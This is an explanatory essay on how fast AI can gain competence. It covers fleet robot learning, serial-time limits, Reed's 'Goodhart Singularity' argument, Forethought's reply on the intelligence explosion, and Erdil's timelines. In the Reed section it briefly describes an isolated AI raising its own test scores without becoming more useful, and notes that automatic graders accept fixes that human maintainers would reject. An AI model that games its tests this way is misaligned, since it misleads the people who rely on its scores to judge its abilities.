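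## Would a very efficient learner still have to wait for experience?

Suppose someone finds an algorithm that learns as much from an hour of experience as a person does and starts with a prior as useful as a newborn's. The time to competence is still E/r, where E is the hours of experience a learner needs and r is the hours of experience it gains per clock hour. The new algorithm would reduce E to at most 117,000 hours, the number of waking hours in twenty years. An AI would need the full twenty years only if, like a child, it could never raise r above one, as Chiang's character Ana assumes.

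### What a machine can do that a child can't

Even if the first such AI took twenty years to train, the second would be ready as soon as someone had copied a file.

Copying also makes it worth paying for far more training than any person could get. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* points out that developers train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. It approximates the amount of work a company's models can do as

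output ∝ I × T^c,

where T is the computing spent on training, I is the computing spent on running the copies, and c is probably about 1. Doubling I pays for twice as many copies and so doubles the output. Doubling T as well makes each copy about twice as productive, so the output quadruples. The rule holds only within limits, since at some point more training stops helping.

A machine can also learn from digital material much faster than real time. A person who never stopped reading would need about 200,000 years to finish DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A model that read the same text in nine months would read more than 250,000 times as fast as the person. As with Chiang's digients, a model that takes too long to train may be out of date by the time it is finished.

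Simulation can also speed up practice. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, according to Transformer. This works because a computer can reproduce the rules of chess exactly, but it can't yet simulate handling a wet glass or dealing with an annoyed customer as exactly.

For experience that has to happen in the real world, the main way to raise r is to use many copies at once. If 10,000 robots each work ten hours a day, they log

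10,000 × 10 = 100,000 hours a day,

or nearly a whole childhood of waking hours. Averaged over day and night, r is about 4,200, and the 117,000 hours take 28 hours to collect.

### Robots that pool their experience

Robots already do this on a smaller scale. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that spent a day learning to pack a phone, a case, a charger, a cable and a manual into a box. Their starting model, which people had trained through demonstrations and corrections, succeeded 79.2% of the time. In about seven hours of work, the robots made 9,834 attempts and gathered 660 hours of combined experience, roughly as many hours as a person is awake in six weeks. The improved model succeeded in 98.3% of 120 trials on two robots that had not taken part. People steering the robots by remote control succeeded 75% of the time.

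The operators gave no further demonstrations. They reset the table after each attempt and recorded whether it had succeeded. After a failure, a program took up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the attempt ended, then searched every robot's successful attempts for similar moments. Training concentrated on what the successful robots had done around those moments, so the model could learn from one robot's success how to handle a situation where another had failed. In a test with 16 robots, the model reached a success rate of 86.7% with this search and 64.2% when it trained on successful attempts chosen at random.

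Larger fleets generally did better when each robot practised for the same length of time. But with only eight robots, the model got worse at both packing the phone and assembling a stool. The researchers suggest that eight robots may not have produced enough varied successes to cover the ways they failed.

Each of these models learned a single task. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the experience of 16 robots to train one model on eight tasks, including brewing tea, mixing cocktails and restocking groceries. The model reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world practice.

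In both fleets, every robot sends its recordings to one central model, so there is no need to merge what separate copies have learned. Sending these recordings gets harder as the fleet grows. The recording of a typical attempt at packing the phone takes up about 1.6 gigabytes, and at that rate 10,000 robots would record over 2,000 terabytes a day.

Alternatively, each copy could adjust its own parameters, and the company could combine them later. But two copies may change the same parameter while learning different things, so combining them could damage what both had learned. The Abu Dhabi team merged five specialist versions of its model with little loss, but those versions had trained separately for less than five days. Copies that had each spent a year in a different office would presumably be harder to merge.

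### Why 100,000 hours a day isn't a childhood a day

A child's 117,000 hours include thousands of different situations, while the 96 robots packed the same kind of box 9,834 times. Statisticians have a formula for how much such overlapping evidence is worth when someone is estimating an average. If every pair of n measurements has a correlation of ρ, together they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

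independent measurements. With a correlation of just 0.01, the 10,000 robots would be worth 99 independent ones, and another 10,000 would add less than one more. Learning a skill is more complicated than estimating an average, but the same thing limits both. A company would gain more by sending its robots to different homes and workplaces than by buying more robots for the same warehouse.

Variety doesn't help with events that are slow to unfold. An AI learning to choose staff could work for 10,000 companies and make 10,000 hires in a week, but it would still need about a year to find out how they had done. If it then changed its approach and tried again, that would take another year. Time that has to pass in sequence like this is called serial time, and adding more learners can't shorten it. A rough formula for the total is

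time to competence = E/r + k × d,

where k is the number of rounds that have to come one after another and d is how long each round takes to give a result. For 10,000 copies, E/r could be 28 hours, but five rounds of hiring would take five years.

Driverless cars are a real example. Transformer describes a case study in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the development of driverless cars with that of AlphaZero. In both cases the software improved by practising, but the cars have taken decades instead of hours because safety and practical problems slowed each round of learning.

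*I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a reason to think that long waits are less common than they seem. Most projects that take months are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks, and a team can do many of those at the same time. One possible exception is a mathematician who spends a year on a single hard conjecture. This is a good argument about how long work takes, but dividing the work doesn't help a learner who needs to see the result. A company can split the work of hiring among ten people, but none of them will know any sooner whether the new employee was a good choice.

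For the competence of an ordinary twenty-year-old, k × d is probably much less than twenty years. Few people that age have made many decisions whose results took years to appear. Most of what they know about slow consequences, such as those of smoking or debt, they learned from other people. They do learn some things firsthand over years, such as how a friendship survives a quarrel, but copies of an AI could follow thousands of friendships at once. The decades-long waits that Transformer mentions, such as sixty years to find out which medicines slow ageing, are for new discoveries, and people have to wait for those too.

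### The Goodhart Singularity

Most of the debate about serial time concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI models would take over AI research and each generation would build a better successor. Within a year or so, they would become superhuman at nearly everything without leaving the data centre. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not have this effect.

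Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice. He thinks the same is true of AI models, and that their abilities are uneven because developers have given them practice at some tasks and not others. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, where an engineer typically spends a week on an environment to correct one observed failure in a leading model. If general ability carried over easily from one task to another, developers wouldn't need to work this way.

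AI companies also lack the problems their models would need to practise on. The internet is full of advice about running a company but has few step-by-step records of someone doing it. Reed compares training a model on that advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, getting AI this good at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other jobs are in that position now.

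Greater sample efficiency doesn't solve this problem, because a learner that gets a thousand times as much from each example still needs examples to learn from. Reed doubts, for instance, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

He also gives two reasons why simulation can't supply the missing practice. One is that an AI in a data centre would have no reliable way to tell whether it was improving. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether models can fix faults in real software, but the people who maintain that software would reject almost half of the fixes that an automatic grader had accepted. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target, so an isolated AI that kept raising its own test scores might seem to be approaching superintelligence without becoming much more useful.

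The other reason, which he calls more speculative, is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows exactly what customers will buy until it is on sale, so even a very intelligent simulator can't look up the answer. Reed takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek. His example is *Twilight Imperium*, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks preparing strategies for it, and they stop being useful about five minutes after play begins.

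Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them, through slow and expensive use across the economy. A company could instead build its own factories and record the workers, but that would also take a lot of time and money. He doesn't rule out superintelligence, but he thinks it won't arrive suddenly from a data centre.

Reed told Transformer that AI research itself needs this kind of experience. The work includes judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects, running computer clusters the size of small cities and making the chips for them. Suppose every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, described their work aloud and answered the AI's questions. Reed suspects that recording enough to begin would take months, that the first attempt at training would fail, and that developers would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind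 of data. Such delays could add several years to the process.

The claim about practice has weakened since Reed's essay appeared in May 2026. By the autumn, leading models could work out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people need, so their skill now transfers further than he described, at least in small worlds with clear goals. The point about grading has held up better, since the same models still fall short at ordinary office work, where good results are harder to define.

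A lack of data is a smaller obstacle to matching a twenty-year-old's competence than to reaching superintelligence. Someone starting at an insurance office has no data about that office, but they become useful within months because they learn quickly on the job. An equally efficient AI would also have to learn by doing the job, but it wouldn't need twenty years.

### Forethought's reply

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that today's algorithms would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. But AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a much more efficient algorithm, perhaps by extending methods developers are already trying. After that, 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. This would provide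 more than 300 years of experience, which at forty hours a week is about 690,000 hours, or six childhoods. This would take longer for skills that only one person has, because the AI would have to follow that person like an apprentice.

Another objection is that AI has improved by using exponentially more data, which can't continue inside a data centre. Forethought answers that better software, by definition, achieves the same results with less data and computing. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments. But some improvements work only when developers train larger models on more data, and Forethought concedes that this could plausibly stop an intelligence explosion. It counts this as a shortage of computing, not of data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also describes such improvements as a possible obstacle but calls the overall effect unclear.

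Data quality may become a problem once AI is better than any human expert. Developers can now pay former bankers to build model spreadsheets, or ask an AI to recreate software that people have already written, but nobody could supply examples of superhuman work. Forethought expects AI to make its own examples by thinking for longer about each one and setting itself problems that are easier to check than to solve. That would be harder than copying experts, so progress would slow.

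New inventions would cause a similar difficulty, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Models understand today's AI methods well because they have read millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use them. If AI systems doing research replaced those methods with a new one, no such material would exist for it, and they might understand it less well than the methods it replaced. They could write practice material themselves, though this would take resources. Forethought adds that human researchers also start with no experience of a new method, and that thousands of AI copies could practise it at the same time.

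Forethought argues that these problems would delay an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If every stage took 50% longer, the first would take six months and the second one and a half, so the second would still take a quarter as long as the first. This argument assumes that every stage slows by the same proportion. If each invention were further from anything in human writing than the last, and so harder to learn, later stages could slow by a larger proportion than earlier ones.

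Forethought is more worried that companies will refuse to share their data. A business may owe its profits to knowledge that its rivals lack, and AI companies currently win customers by promising "we will never train on your data". An AI company could offer to pay more than the data is worth to its owner, but even then a deal might fail. Forethought imagines three firms in the sandwich industry, selling bread, butter and cheese, that each make $1 a year:

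| Firms that sell their data | Total profit | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | Each firm gets $1 |
| Two | $5 | The firm that held out gets $4, leaving $1 for the other two |
| All three | $9 | An equal split would give each $3 |

If all three firms sell, each makes $3, but a firm that holds out alone makes $4. If all three hold out for this reason, they each stay at $1. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is. It suggests that AI companies could train a separate model for each firm and promise not to use it anywhere else, though each model would then have less experience to learn from. It guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of an intelligence explosion.

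### The premise they disagree about

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Forethought says a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, and Reed told Transformer the same. Both sides also think an AI would need some data from a job to learn it.

They disagree about whether an algorithm that learns efficiently from digital tasks would also learn efficiently at real jobs. Forethought thinks it would. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn either game. Transformers, the type of network in today's language models, were designed for text but also work for sound, images and controlling robots. Human brains evolved among hunter-gatherers, yet they can learn string theory. AI researchers could test a new algorithm on tasks as different as *World of Warcraft* and government computer systems, plus a few physical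 jobs, and keep changing it until it worked on all of them.

Reed considers an AI that leaves the data centre knowing little about most jobs but able to learn any of them quickly. He doubts that anyone could develop it there, because researchers can't tell which of two learning algorithms is better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. During evolution, every brain faced such problems in the real world.

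Forethought's examples are good evidence that a learning algorithm can work in a new area, but weaker evidence that it will learn as efficiently there. Transformers can control robots, but they need an enormous amount of data to do it. EfficientZero V2 quickly surpasses people at some Atari games but does very badly at others. If efficiency varies this much between simple video games, good results on digital tasks may not predict how quickly an AI will learn to run a nursery school. Testing on a wider range of tasks would reduce this risk, and Reed's argument doesn't rule out that the few real jobs in Forethought's plan could reveal a bad algorithm.

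The plan also requires AI researchers that learn inefficiently to discover how to learn efficiently. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel compares this to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. A reader of Forethought's essay raised the related problem that good researchers develop a sense of which ideas are promising, and have to keep updating it from a few results as their field changes. An AI that needs thousands of examples might not keep up with the changes its own discoveries cause. Forethought expects people to keep doing the parts of research with the least data for a while, and thinks AI could manage without human help by constantly checking and testing. Searching for sample efficiency may also take less judgement than other research, because its results are easy to check.

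### Erdil's case for slower progress

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, thinks the explosion itself is unlikely. He puts the probability at about 10% that, within the following decade, algorithms will improve ten times as fast as before for several months while the supply of computing no more than doubles. He thinks a researcher's job is about as messy as other office work, so AI is unlikely to master research much sooner than the rest. Even millions of automated researchers would need real-world data and computing power for their experiments, and adding more researchers wouldn't supply either.

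His median estimate for AI to do all the work that people can do remotely was about twenty years from April 2025, with a 30% chance of ten years or less. Part of the reasoning concerns how much computing so many AI workers would need. He uses the same figure as Cotra for one brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10 billion people's brains would perform 10²⁵. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in twenty years' time. Spending $10 trillion a year would then provide

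(3 × 10²⁰ × 10¹³) ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 10²⁶ operations a second,

or ten times as much as all those brains. Erdil takes this as a reasonable point at which to expect AI to do more of the world's work than people.

Erdil does expect very rapid growth eventually, but only after AI has spread through much of the economy. AI workers would then help build more chips and would generate data as they worked. Like Reed, he thinks wide use has to come before the fastest progress. He has a commercial interest in the question, since he and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize (Dwarkesh Podcast, *AGI is still 30 years away*).

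Some of Erdil's evidence is now dated, especially his extrapolation from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia. The computing estimate is also for replacing every remote worker, not for how long one AI would take to become competent. Replacing all those workers would take billions of brains' worth of computing, but training and running a single AI as capable as a twenty-year-old might take very little of that. Such an AI could exist for years before there were enough chips for it to do most of the world's office work.
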